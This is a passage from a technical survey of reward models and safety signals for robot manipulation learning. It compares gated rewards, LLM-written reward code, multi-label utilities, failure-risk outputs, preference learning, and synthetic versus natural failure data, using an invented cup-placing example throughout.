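Here d is the largest distance between selected parts of the robot and the matching parts of the body, and d₀ was 30 centimetres for the person. When the robot lets go and the distance grows, the gate closes and the transport reward disappears. The baseline also lacked other parts of the method, but in a separate test with a large ball, the robot threw the ball when the reward had no gate and carried it when the reward included the gate.

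A gate could discourage throwing the cup, but its threshold would have to be set carefully. If d₀ were 30 centimetres, a robot that dropped the cup from 20 centimetres would still receive more than half of its transport reward while the cup fell.

While placing the person, some policies pushed against the simulated wheelchair hard enough to tip a real one. A penalty for tipping the chair could not have detected this because the simulated chair was fixed to the floor. Miller and colleagues instead enlarged the chair's collision shape in the simulation, which kept the robot away from the real chair.

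### Reward code written by language models

Liang and colleagues name Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards among the methods that use a language model to write the reward code. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, starts from the complaints and requests a person makes, in ordinary speech, about the robot behaviour they watch. One model identifies what the comment refers to, using earlier comments and images from the attempt. The system then divides the new goal into stages and writes the reward code, and a policy trains on that code in simulation.

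When one person found the robot "way too fast", the system added a term of the form

$$r\leftarrow r-0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[v>0.02]$$

where v is a speed that the code reads from the simulator. This penalty differs from the squared one that Yin and colleagues used. It costs 0.5 per step at any speed above the limit, so it gives no reason to slow down from 0.3 to 0.1 if the robot can't also get below 0.02.

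Srivastava and colleagues tested the system on 116 comments in five simulated environments. They report an average success rate of 87% and human satisfaction of 86%. Roboticists who read the code scored it 78% for matching the comments. The person could choose a favourite from up to three trained policies, which probably raised satisfaction.

The success rate is weak evidence that the robot followed the comment, because the generated code also defines success. Srivastava and colleagues point this out, and report that when they removed the step that interprets the comment, the code often changed very little from the previous version. The new policy could then succeed often without doing what the person had asked for.

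This approach can turn an implicit criterion into an explicit term, but only after someone notices the fault. In the cup task, someone might ask the robot to avoid the bowl only after the bowl has fallen.

Language models can also add unwanted penalties. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used an unrevised reward written by a language model as a starting point for learning from human preferences. For a simulated walking robot, the code penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, although neither was a mistake in the task. This reward favoured not walking at all, so learning had to undo part of it first. The same approach did better on Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, where it was the strongest of the three starting points tested. In the cup task, a similar error might be to penalise any movement near the bowl, which would push the robot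 towards stopping early, as in E.

### Five labels for one short movement

A learned model can estimate quality and safety from video, so it needs the simulator's measurements, or human judgements, only to create its training labels. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach in detail to choose better training examples for a VLA. A video model predicts what the camera would see if the robot carried out a candidate sequence of actions, and a reward model scores the predicted video. However, a grasp that looks firm in the prediction may slip in reality.

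They executed 32,000 action sequences in simulation, each up to eight commands long, or 0.4 seconds, and paired each execution with a predicted video. From the execution they computed five labels between 0 and 1:

| Label | What it describes | Signals used |
|---|---|---|
| Progress (P) | Advance towards completion | Success status, simulator reward, approach to the target, changes in relevant objects |
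| Goal correctness (G) | Whether the robot acts on the right object and goal | Contact with the target object, approach to the goal location, task conditions |
| Manipulation quality (M) | How effective grasping, carrying and placing are | Gripper engagement, motion of the object and gripper |
| Safety proxy (S) | Risk from abnormal contact and motion | Unusual contacts, excessive actions, commands at their limits, abrupt changes of state |
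| Execution stability (E) | How smooth the execution is | Smoothness of actions, reversals, jitter, repeated opening and closing of the gripper |

"Safety proxy" is a fair name because the label combines signs of danger but doesn't define what the robot must not do. A gentle push can move the bowl to the edge of the table without unusual force. Jerky motion can lower both stability and safety even if the arm touches nothing.

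The labels combine into a single utility:

$$v=(0.35P+0.30G+0.20M+0.15E)\,(0.35+0.65S)$$

The bracket on the left is a weighted average of everything except safety. The safety factor multiplies that average by 1 if S is 1 and by 0.35 if S is 0. Two caps can then apply. If neither progress nor goal correctness reaches 0.67, the utility cannot exceed 0.666, however smooth the movement was. If safety is below 0.34, the utility cannot exceed 0.339. If both conditions hold, the 0.339 cap applies.

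Without the safety cap, a movement with perfect scores elsewhere and S just below 0.34 would have a utility of about 0.57. The cap reduces it to 0.339. At S = 0.34 the cap no longer applies and the utility is about 0.57, so a tiny difference in the safety label can change the utility by more than 0.2.

This formula only produces training targets. The trained model predicts whether each of the five labels is low, medium or high, and a separate output predicts the utility directly from the same video, instruction and actions. The two outputs can therefore disagree, and a prediction of low safety doesn't cap the predicted utility, which is used to rank the candidates.

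Kong and colleagues add an auditor, a small network trained to recognise cases where the predicted utility is much too high. Its inputs include the predicted utility, the five predicted labels and their uncertainty. A new candidate replaces the existing training example only if its predicted utility is more than 0.15 higher and the auditor's risk score is at most 0.5.

The extra labels improved ranking slightly. A model trained on utility alone picked the best of five candidates from predicted videos in 31.0% of cases. Adding labels for progress and goal correctness raised this to 32.6%, and using all five labels raised it to 33.1%. When Kong and colleagues shuffled the labels for manipulation quality, safety and stability among the examples, accuracy fell to 29.2%, so the model was learning something from those three. Because they shuffled the three together, the contribution of safety alone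 remains unknown. Accuracy was 50.5% with recordings of the actual executions instead of predicted videos, so video quality mattered far more than the number of labels.

They then trained the OpenVLA policy on the selected examples and tested it on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. It succeeded in 76.3% of attempts, compared with 73.3% after training on the existing examples. The same procedure gave 75.4% with only the labels for progress and goal correctness, and 74.6% with utility alone. These are averages over three training runs. On one of the four groups of tasks, success fell by a percentage point compared with training on the existing examples. The tests measured only success, so they don't show whether the policy also became gentler or had fewer collisions.

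A test on a real robot did measure execution quality. The system chose one attempt from each of 60 sets of five recorded attempts. When it chose by predicted utility alone, 45 of the chosen attempts completed the task, 35 of them cleanly, meaning with a stable result and no collision, contact with a wrong object or unnecessary recovery. Adding the auditor and the required margin of 0.15 increased completions by two, to 47, and clean completions by seven, to 42.

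In one of these sets, the model scored a collision above a clean push despite having been trained with a safety label. The robot pushed a block across a line in both attempts, but in one it hit and displaced an obstacle. The model gave that attempt a predicted utility of 0.83 and the clean one 0.62. The auditor rejected the collision with a risk score of 0.72. Kong and colleagues did not train a policy on these real recordings, so the test covers only selection.

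### Risk of failure and rubric scores

The word "risk" can also refer to task failure rather than safety. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with one output for progress and another for the probability that the attempt will eventually fail. In the paper's example, a robot pushes a misaligned connector towards a socket. Progress rises as the connector gets closer, but so does the chance that it will jam. Pulling back to realign the connector lowers progress but makes success more likely.

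They define the risk for a planned sequence of actions A as

$$f=\Pr(y=0\mid h,A,g,b;\pi)$$

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, h is the history so far, g is the task, b is the remaining time and π is the policy that will continue afterwards. The value can change when the policy improves, even if the planned action stays the same, because a better policy may recover from a bad start. Tan, Tu and colleagues therefore update the risk output between rounds of policy training.

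The reward for a transition that lasts ℓ steps is

$$r=\eta\,d(2y-1)-\rho\,\ell\Delta t-\beta f+\alpha\big[(1-d)\gamma^{\ell}\Phi'-\Phi\big]$$

Here d is 1 when the task ends and 0 before that. From left to right, the terms reward success and penalise failure at the end, penalise time taken, penalise risk, and reward a rise in progress from Φ to Φ′. The Greek letters in front of the terms are weights. The progress values again largely cancel, but the risk penalties add up. Tan, Tu and colleagues warn that the sum of these penalties is not the probability of failure for the whole attempt and does not guarantee safety. They also note that a large β can make the policy too cautious.

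In simulated tests on tasks left out of training, FIERCE gave a randomly chosen failed attempt a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one with probability 0.82, compared with 0.81 for the best comparison method. Halfway through an attempt, the probability for FIERCE was 0.69. The risk output is therefore useful but far from certain, particularly while the robot still has time to change course.

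In the cup task, each attempt gets a single risk label based on whether it succeeded in the end. If the success test checks only that the cup is on the shelf, C counts as a success despite the fallen bowl, and the risk output might learn that knocking over the bowl is harmless. The risk output would help with B if the cup fell before the attempt ended. To make it a safety output, the developers would have to count a fallen bowl as a failure.

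A rubric is a more direct way to request a separate judgement of safety. In *VeriFine*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a judge for driving and robot navigation that returns an overall score, scores on individual criteria and, optionally, an explanation. For driving, one group of criteria covers whether the planned action follows the instruction and is safe. Another covers whether the reasoning behind the action is based on what the camera shows, includes the relevant parts of the scene and connects them correctly to the action. The judge is a VLM, which Zhou and colleagues compress into a smaller model for training.

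The separate scores make the judge easier to correct. People can change the safety score for an example without changing the others, or clarify a criterion that was too vague. A training system can also use the scores to find which kinds of mistake a policy makes repeatedly and select examples for them. But when the driving policy learns by reinforcement, its reward is the overall score, so the safety score has no separate effect on the policy.

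The driving model's reasoning score rose from 60.6 to 71.6 after three rounds of revising the judge and training new policies. A separate judge produced these scores by comparing answers with human annotations. Zhou and colleagues built both judges, and neither the score nor the tasks involve a robot arm touching objects. The experiment is stronger evidence for using rubrics to organise feedback than for any particular measure of safe manipulation.

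*SkillWeaver* (2026) uses a similar idea for manipulation. It prompts a VLM to judge whether the robot has completed the current step and whether its action was safe. The VLM receives before-and-after images, object positions and contact information. If the robot can measure contact, this information could reveal a brief touch that the images miss. Separate outputs do not necessarily include one for safety, and none of Robometer's three covers it.

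### Combining the scores

A ranking or an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm requires one number. Suppose a model scores the five cup rollouts from 0 to 1 on progress (P), quality (Q) and safety (S). The values in the table are invented, and four rules each combine them into a total.

The sum is 0.6P + 0.2Q + 0.2S. The product is S(0.75P + 0.25Q), which keeps the sum's 3:1 weighting of progress to quality. The capped sum equals the sum but cannot exceed 0.339 if S is below 0.34. The last column applies Kong and colleagues' formula and both of their caps, using P for progress and goal correctness and Q for manipulation quality and stability.

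| Rollout | P | Q | S | Sum | Product | Capped sum | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean placement | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| B: cup over the edge | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| C: bowl knocked over | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| D: cup dropped | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| E: stops early | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

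All four rules rank A first, but they don't all order C and E the same way. The sum ranks the robot that knocked over the bowl above the one that stopped early, while the other three rules rank it below.

In a sum, progress compensates for harm at a fixed rate. C loses 0.9 of its safety score, which lowers its total by 0.18, while E loses 0.4 of its progress, which lowers its total by 0.24. To rank E above C, the weight on safety would have to be more than four ninths of the weight on progress, or about 0.27 if progress keeps its weight of 0.6. A designer can choose such a weight, but has to know in advance which trade-offs between progress and harm are acceptable. Constrained optimisation instead limits violations separately from the sum.

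The sum also rewards a robot for being safe even if it does no work. A robot that never moves might have P = 0, Q = 0 and S = 1, which gives it 0.2 under the sum and 0 under the product.

Multiplying the rest of the score by a safety score S means that a safety problem lowers the total more when the rest of the attempt is good. This makes sense if a badly unsafe success should score close to zero. It also requires the numerical values of S to be meaningful, since S = 0.5 halves the total. If the model can only rank D as less safe than B, there is no basis for halving the score. Multiplication also leaves little incentive to make further progress after a serious violation. With S at 0.1, raising progress from 0.6 to 1 adds only 0.03, compared with 0.3 when S is 1. Kong and colleagues reduce this effect by keeping the safety factor at or above 0.35.

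Multiplying the base reward by a safety score S also works only if the base reward isn't negative. If an unsafe attempt has a base reward of −1 and S = 0.1, its final reward is −0.1, which is higher than that of a safe attempt with the same base reward.

A cap requires a meaningful threshold. It leaves D unchanged because 0.5 is above the threshold, whereas the product cuts D's score to 0.40. Below the threshold, very different accidents can receive the same score. For example, a rollout that knocked over a bowl and one that struck a person would both get 0.339 if they otherwise scored well. Finishing the task may also add nothing to a total that is already at the cap.

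An error of ε in the predicted safety S changes the sum by 0.2ε and the product by (0.75P + 0.25Q)ε, which is 0.975ε for A and C, almost five times as much. The capped sum changes at the same rate as the sum unless the error moves S across the threshold, in which case the total can jump.

Suppose the arm hides the falling bowl, and the model gives C a safety score of 0.9 instead of 0.1. C's sum rises from 0.80 to 0.96, its product from 0.10 to 0.88, and its capped sum from 0.34 to 0.96. The product and capped sum now rank C second instead of last, because a strict rule only works if the model detects the violation.

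False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the model misclassifies a harmless shadow as a collision and gives A a safety score of 0.3, the sum falls to 0.84 and A stays in first place. The product falls to 0.29, which puts A below B, D and E, and the capped sum falls to 0.34, which ties A with C for last place. A designer who trusts the safety output only moderately therefore has some reason to prefer the sum, even though it is too lenient towards C.

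Such errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. *SafeStage* (2026), a manipulation safety benchmark, compared its automatic safety checks with human judgements of 240 simulated rollouts. It found close agreement but warns that people can miss brief contacts and small clearance violations in the rendered videos. A model that sees only video may miss the same events, and would then overestimate S most often for light, short collisions. A bowl that stayed on its side in full view would be easier to detect.

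The result also depends on whether the product is applied at each step or once per rollout. Suppose C lasts 100 steps and the model gives a safety score of 0.1 during the five steps in which the bowl falls, then 1 again because the arm is moving normally. If each step is otherwise worth 1, multiplying by the safety score at each step gives a total of 95.5 out of 100. Averaging S over the rollout and multiplying once gives the same total, so both methods barely penalize the fall. Multiplying once by the lowest safety score in the rollout gives 10. The lowest score is the better choice for a constraint that must hold throughout the task, although a single false alarm then lowers the total for the whole rollout.

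## Teaching the criteria with comparisons and examples of bad behaviour

People find it hard to give numbers for the weights in a weighted sum of scores or the labels for a safety output, but most can watch two rollouts and say which they prefer. A model can learn scores from many such choices, and those scores depend on which rollouts people compared and what question they answered.

### How choices become scores

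The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each rollout i a utility u, a number that nobody observes directly, and assumes that the probability of preferring i to j is a logistic function of the difference in utility:

$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma(u_i-u_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

If two rollouts have equal utility, people choose each half the time. If the difference is 2, they choose the better one about 88% of the time. In a reward model, a neural network computes u from the video, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

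$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma(u_{\text{chosen}}-u_{\text{rejected}})$$

Adding 10 to every utility changes none of these probabilities, so a utility on its own can't show whether a rollout was acceptable. The difference between two utilities reflects how consistently people prefer one rollout to the other, not how serious the fault is. If everyone prefers the rollout that leaves a cup one centimetre further from the edge, training pushes the two utilities apart just as it would if the robot had injured someone in the other rollout.

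### What an overall preference leaves open

Suppose that utility depends only on progress P and safety S:

$$u=w_P P+w_S S$$

In the invented scores used earlier for the cup task, the clean placement A has P = 1 and S = 1. C, in which the robot knocks over the bowl, has P = 1 and S = 0.1. E, in which it stops early, has P = 0.6 and S = 1. In a new rollout, F, the robot knocks over the bowl and then stops early, so P = 0.6 and S = 0.1. Execution quality is the same in all four.

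If people only ever compare A with F and choose A 88% of the time, the weights must satisfy 0.4w_P + 0.9w_S = 2. Many pairs of weights do:

| Weight on progress | Weight on safety | Predicted choice of A over F | Predicted choice of C over E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 2.5 | 1.11 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.22 | 88% | 12% |

All three models fit the data equally well, but they differ completely on whether finishing the task makes up for the fallen bowl. More comparisons of A with F would not resolve this, because progress and safety always change together in that pair. A data set that contrasts skilled demonstrations with failed policy attempts may have a similar problem, since the demonstrators probably also moved more carefully.

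The robots in A and C both finish and differ only in safety, so comparing them isolates the weight on safety. If people choose A 80% of the time, then 0.9w_S = log 4 and that weight is about 1.5. Comparing C with E sets progress against safety. If people choose E two thirds of the time, the weight on progress is about 1.7.

A real reward model has to find features in the video that predict people's choices, because it doesn't receive P and S as inputs. With data like A and F, it can use whichever feature is easiest to detect. A cup on a shelf may be easier to detect than a collision, because the cup stays in view for many frames and the collision may last for only one or two.

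### A separate comparison for each criterion

Some pairs are also hard for people to judge. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one rollout it picks up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Annotators who must name one overall winner may answer inconsistently, and the model then learns from noisy labels.

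In their method, annotators judge each criterion separately. They watch two complete rollouts side by side and choose the better one for speed, for smoothness and so on. They can mark the two as equal, in which case training skips that criterion. The annotators wrote the criteria themselves for the toast task, while the researchers fixed them beforehand for the other three real-robot tasks (setting a table, folding shorts and putting a cube into a bowl).

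A single reward model, built on a VLM, takes a rollout τ and the name of a criterion l and returns a score r(τ | l). Its loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula once per criterion:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k}\log\sigma\big(r(\tau_k^{\text{chosen}}\mid l_k)-r(\tau_k^{\text{rejected}}\mid l_k)\big)$$

The chosen rollout can differ between criteria. Because the criterion is text, the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as similar even if different annotators used them. This matters when annotators choose their own words, as in the toast task, where they made over 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of rollouts using 41 different labels.

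With C and E, an annotator could prefer C for completion and E for safety without deciding how much the bowl matters relative to completing the task. The data would still have to include such pairs. If annotators saw only A and F, they would prefer A on both criteria every time, and the model could use the same visual feature for both.

Torne and colleagues write the scores into the policy's instruction instead of adding them together to train it. Each training rollout comes with its scores on the chosen criteria, rescaled so that 0 is the average in the data set, and the policy learns to reproduce rollouts with those scores. When the robot is in use, an operator can ask for high scores or change the balance between the criteria without retraining the policy.

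On the four real-robot tasks, the policies succeeded in 75% of attempts on average, with 20 attempts per task. The best alternative, imitating the original demonstrations plus successful rollouts, reached 37%. Policies trained on one overall preference reached 33%. They reached 34% when annotators supplied many more comparisons, bringing the number of labels close to the new method's, so the number of labels alone doesn't explain the gain.

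Some of the improvement was in execution. In the table task, policies trained only on success put the plates in the right places but often dropped them, much as the robot drops the cup in D. In a simulated task where dropping an object counted as failure, policies trained on overall preferences often released objects from too high. They succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 84% for policies trained with the new method, but this difference is small and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

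It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the reward model. In the same simulated task, Torne and colleagues averaged the scores from the reward model trained on separate criteria and used the average to weight the training examples, but success was only 18%. That version changed both how the scores were combined and the training method, so either could explain the low success rate.

The evidence on safety is also limited. The researchers measured success and speed but didn't count collisions or damage. They list damage to the surroundings as a criterion for the table task, but their sample instruction for that policy covers only where each item goes and how formal the setting is. The scores are relative to the data set, so if most of the recorded robots hit the bowl hard, one that hit it gently could score well for safety. A high score would then mean that the robot was safer than usual,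 which is weaker than satisfying a safety constraint.

Annotators worked about 1.85 times faster per label than with overall preferences, because they answered several questions after watching each pair of videos once. Five labels for a pair would take roughly 2.7 times as long as one overall preference. *FARPLS* (2024) tested an interface designed to help people settle on criteria and notice details. Each of 42 participants labelled 105 pairs of simple pick-and-place rollouts, using either this interface or a conventional one. The new interface made labels more consistent without raising mental effort, but people took longer. Consistent labels can still be wrong if everyone overlooks the same brief contact.

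### Robometer's comparisons

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) obtains most of its comparisons without asking anyone for a preference. It is designed to learn from failed attempts, which are difficult to label with progress. A robot may advance, slip and advance again, so elapsed time doesn't measure its progress. It is much easier to rank a successful demonstration of the same task above the failed attempt.

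They assembled over one million rollouts from 21 kinds of robot platform and from people, including many failed and mediocre attempts. A program then creates pairs from this collection in several ways:

- It takes two rollouts with the same instruction and prefers the successful one, or the one with the higher recorded progress.
- It takes rollouts of different tasks, keeps one of the instructions and prefers the rollout that belongs to it. The other gets a progress target of zero.
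- It takes part of a demonstration and prefers the forward version to one that contains a reversed segment.

The model receives eight frames from each video, so it can't use length as a sign of quality. It estimates progress and success for each frame of the first video, then predicts which of the two better completes the task. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

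Demonstrations supply the usual t/T targets for progress, while failed rollouts without progress labels are used through the comparisons. For each comparison, the network takes both videos as input and produces one preference output for the pair, instead of subtracting two separate utilities as in Bradley–Terry. The comparisons therefore influence the progress scores only because all the outputs share a network, and the progress scores can rank two rollouts differently from the preference output.

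Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested the parts of this recipe separately. They measured value-order correlation (VOC), which shows whether scores rise over the course of a recording, and Kendall's τ, which compares the model's ranking of failed, suboptimal and successful rollouts with the correct one. Kendall's τ is 1 if the rankings match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

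| Training | VOC, simulation | Ranking, simulation | VOC, new real scenes | Ranking, new real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed rollouts | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and preferences, with failed rollouts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

On the new real scenes, the ranking score doubled while VOC hardly changed. Comparisons helped even without failed rollouts in the data, and adding the failures helped further. But the data was not enough by itself, since the ranking score on the real scenes fell to 0.01 when a smaller network without VLM pretraining learned from the same kinds of data, including the failures.

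These results concern how well the robot did the whole task. The program picks the winner of each same-instruction pair by outcome or final progress, although Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues describe these pairs as teaching execution quality. Two demonstrations that both finish the task have the same final progress, so they produce no such pair, even if one robot knocked over a bowl. C could lose to A only if a person had given C a lower score, which is possible in the part of the data from RoboArena, where evaluators rated each rollout.

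Robometer's developers acknowledge that it can miss faults in contact force or grip until they become visible, and that its pretraining does not cover safety-critical states. They suggest adding a safety output, similar to the existing success output, and training it on safety labels, which someone would have to supply.

### What each kind of negative example can teach

Robot data sets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so developers often manufacture failures from them. These negative examples teach different things, as the cup task illustrates:

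| Negative example | Cup task | What a model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rewound video | The cup moves back off the shelf | Undoing the task lowers the score |
| Clipped episode | A ends halfway, which resembles E | Unfinished work earns only partial credit |
| Changed instruction | A, with the instruction "put the bowl on the shelf" | The score depends on the instruction |
| Simulated failure | The bowl falls in a simulator | Faults that the simulator produces and the labels penalise |
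| Natural failure | A robot really makes the mistake in B, C or D | Faults that occur in practice, if someone marks them |

A rewound video is a poor imitation of a drop. As Liang, Lin and colleagues point out in their survey, a dropped object falls forwards in time. A reversed lift shows a cup descending steadily in the gripper instead of slipping out and bouncing. Clipping a video avoids this problem because every remaining frame is real. However, the robot did nothing wrong before the clipped recording stopped, so clipping can't show what a collision looks like.

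Changing the instruction teaches the model to check which task the robot performed. Liang, Lin and colleagues distinguish this from recognising a wrong destination, where the instruction stays the same and one relation in the scene changes. Changed instructions could also teach explicit constraints. A video of C could receive a lower score under "put the cup on the shelf without touching the bowl" than under the original instruction. This requires a video with a collision, and it could undermine implicit criteria. If C keeps a full score under the original instruction, the model learns that a fallen bowl matters only when the instruction mentions it.

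Simulators can produce the collision itself. *DenseReward* (2026) trains a model to score every frame from the instruction, the current image and earlier images. The training data are simulated rollouts with failures and recoveries, so the scores can fall when the robot loses progress and rise again when it recovers. Liang, Lin and colleagues report that the model scored frames better than general VLMs and existing robot reward models in both simulated and real manipulation. They also used it to guide reinforcement learning and model predictive control, which chooses actions by predicting their consequences.

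A simulator can label the exact moment a failure starts, but it can only produce failures that its designers included and its physics allows. If a bowl cannot tip over in the simulation, the simulation will never produce an example of C. A model might also learn to recognise quirks of the simulation instead of the failure. DenseReward's output measures task progress, so a fallen bowl lowers the label only if it counts as lost progress.

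Natural failures come from robots that were trying to do the task. They include combinations that nobody thought to script, such as a grip that slips only when the arm turns. But a recording of C is a useful negative example only if its label penalises the fallen bowl.

### RoboReward from data to robot

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) combines natural failures with clipped episodes and changed instructions. It starts with demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, at most 1,200 from each data set in the collection, and gives each demonstration the top grade of 5. A language model corrects the spelling and grammar of the instructions.

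To make a negative example, a VLM describes a successful video in detail. Language models then propose other instructions that the same video satisfies only partly or not at all. If a robot puts a pepper into a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" might earn partial credit because the robot moved the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" would earn the lowest grade. The pipeline also cuts videos short at early, middle and late points, keeping the original instruction. A VLM checks both kinds of example against the grading rules and rejects those that don't fit.

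Lee and colleagues took the natural failures from RoboArena and converted its evaluators' scores to grades. The complete training set has 45,072 episode-grade pairs. They used it to train two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to grade a rollout in a single step, because the labelling pipeline would be too slow to run during reinforcement learning.

The grades refer to the state at the end:

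| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but major or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement missing |
| 5 | All requirements satisfied |

Lee and colleagues chose grades over a plain success label after policies in simulation learned faster from a model that estimated progress. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to assign consistently.

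In the cup task, E would get a low or middling grade and A a 5. D would also get a 5, because the cup ends up standing on the shelf. C would too, unless the grader treats an upright bowl as an unstated requirement. Similarly, every demonstration starts with a 5, even if the operator bumped into something. Only the RoboArena scores give the model a human judgement that might take such faults into account.

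The benchmark contains 2,831 episodes with instructions that don't appear in the training data. A person checked each grade against the video. The main measure is the average difference, in points, between the predicted and correct grades. The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.665, compared with 0.892 for the same VLM before this training. Among the 22 models tested, GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691. Errors varied considerably between robots, and on one set of recordings with two arms, RoboReward's average error was 1.394.

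This measure weights overrating and underrating equally. Grading a success as 3 or a partial failure as 5 counts as a two-point error, although the second mistake is more dangerous when a policy is optimized for high scores.

Lee and colleagues also retrained the smaller model without some of the negative examples. The numbers below are average errors, so lower is better.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena episodes only |
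|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped episodes | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clipped episodes or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

They conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from one robot platform, are too narrow for a general reward model. The rise from 0.845 to 1.450 supports this on the benchmark. But outside the RoboArena episodes, the benchmark's negative examples were made the same way as the manufactured training examples, by clipping episodes and changing instructions. The manufactured examples clearly help the model recognise more examples of that type on other robots, though they made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. Every version of the model was trained on RoboArena, so the comparison doesn't show how much the natural failures contributed.

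The robot experiment used the larger model as a reward for two tasks the model had not seen, putting a toy monkey on a towel and opening a drawer. For comparison, a person gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

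These are success rates over 20 attempts, so a difference of 10 percentage points is two attempts. The robot clearly learned something useful from RoboReward's rewards, but rewards given by people worked better. Even the human reward counted only success, so the experiment can't show whether either policy handled the toy or the drawer gently.

### Telling a model about failures

Tian and colleagues tested a way to use natural failures without retraining. After finding that progress models often disagreed with RoboArena's evaluators, they added negative examples to the prompt of GVL, the method that asks a VLM to score shuffled frames. This also let them vary how much information accompanied each failure.

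They first had a language model condense the evaluators' written comments on each task into a short list of common faults, such as grasping the right object but not releasing it. They gave GVL this list before it scored a rollout, but its agreement with people didn't improve significantly.

Next they added images from real rollouts that showed these faults. Accuracy rose by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing, pushing and pulling. Failures in these tasks tend to be obvious, such as taking the wrong object or missing it. The images didn't help with tool use, where a robot might appear to be making progress while making unsafe contact or putting something down in an unstable place.

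The last version also included a score for every frame of the failed rollout. With these scores, accuracy rose by roughly 10% even on tool use and pouring. In one example, a robot dropped a wiper after a promising start. GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only when its prompt contained a scored failure.

Tian and colleagues generated the frame scores with GVL rather than collecting them from people. They ran GVL ten times on a pair of rollouts and looked for a set of scores whose totals put the pair in the order that the human evaluator preferred. They then used the scores of the worse rollout as the example. This method selects for totals in the right order but doesn't guarantee that the score falls at the right moment. It may also provide useful frame scores with much less human work than labelling every frame by hand.

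The results probably overstate the benefit for a new task, because the written comments came from evaluators of the same tasks and the pairs used to select frame scores came from the evaluation set. A developer scoring a new task may have no failed attempts or human preferences for it. The experiment does show that mentioning a fault in words was not enough for this VLM, at least with this prompt. That weakens the objection that VLMs were already trained on plenty of accidents from the internet and need no examples of robot failures.

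### How much bad data to collect

Tian and colleagues call on companies and laboratories to release large sets of failed, clumsy and hazardous robot behaviour. They explain that such behaviour is harder to collect than bad answers from a chatbot. A language model can produce thousands of answers in parallel for people to read immediately, but a robot's actions have to run on hardware before anyone can judge them. Each attempt takes time, someone has to reset the scene, and a mistake can break the robot or something near it.

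Much of Tian and colleagues' proposal relies on recordings of failures that already happen during development and ordinary use, rather than on staged accidents. Researchers usually discard these recordings because they want successful examples for imitation, but keeping them would add little physical risk. Companies may still hesitate to publish videos of their robots' accidents, and recordings from homes or workplaces raise privacy problems. The proposal therefore also calls for common formats and careful release practices. Some collections already exist. Liang, Lin and colleagues mention RoboMIND, which includes about 5,000 failures by human operators, with notes on the causes.

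The evidence that synthetic failures are enough is fairly good for coarse distinctions but weaker for execution quality and safety. Clipped episodes, changed instructions and rewound video helped models to recognise unfinished work and mismatched tasks. Failures generated in the simulator also considerably improved the ranking in Robometer's simulated test. However, RoboReward's manufactured negatives didn't improve its grades on natural rollouts, and none of these experiments compared equal numbers of synthetic and natural failures on rollouts that finish the task but differ in how carefully they do it.

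Tian and colleagues accept a role for synthetic data but expect simulation alone to miss complex physical effects and rare cases. They propose using real failures to improve a simulator, which then generates more varied failures. In the cup task, a few recordings of falling bowls could show how easily a bowl tips, and the simulator could vary its size, position and contents. They also consider having the reward model report its uncertainty, but reject this as a substitute for examples of bad behaviour. If a model has been trained only on good behaviour, there is little basis for estimating how often it will rate bad behaviour as good.

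The right mixture also depends on the hazard. A laboratory can easily knock over a plastic bowl a hundred times, so it has little reason to rely on simulation for C. Developers can't collect recordings of a robot arm striking someone in the same way, so for that constraint they will have to use simulation, mannequins and the few accidents that people report. They will also have little real data to check whether the model detects the danger.

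## Testing reward models on recorded executions

Developers can test a reward model before a robot learns from it by using the model to score recorded rollouts and comparing the scores with a reference. The easiest reference to obtain is the time of each frame, which contains no information about what the robot did. Better references require people to mark what happened in each recording, and people can usually mark only what a camera shows.

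### Value-order correlation

Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC) together with GVL, and it is now a common test of progress models. The tester takes a recording of a successful rollout, gets a score v for each of N frames and computes the rank correlation ρ between the scores and the times t:

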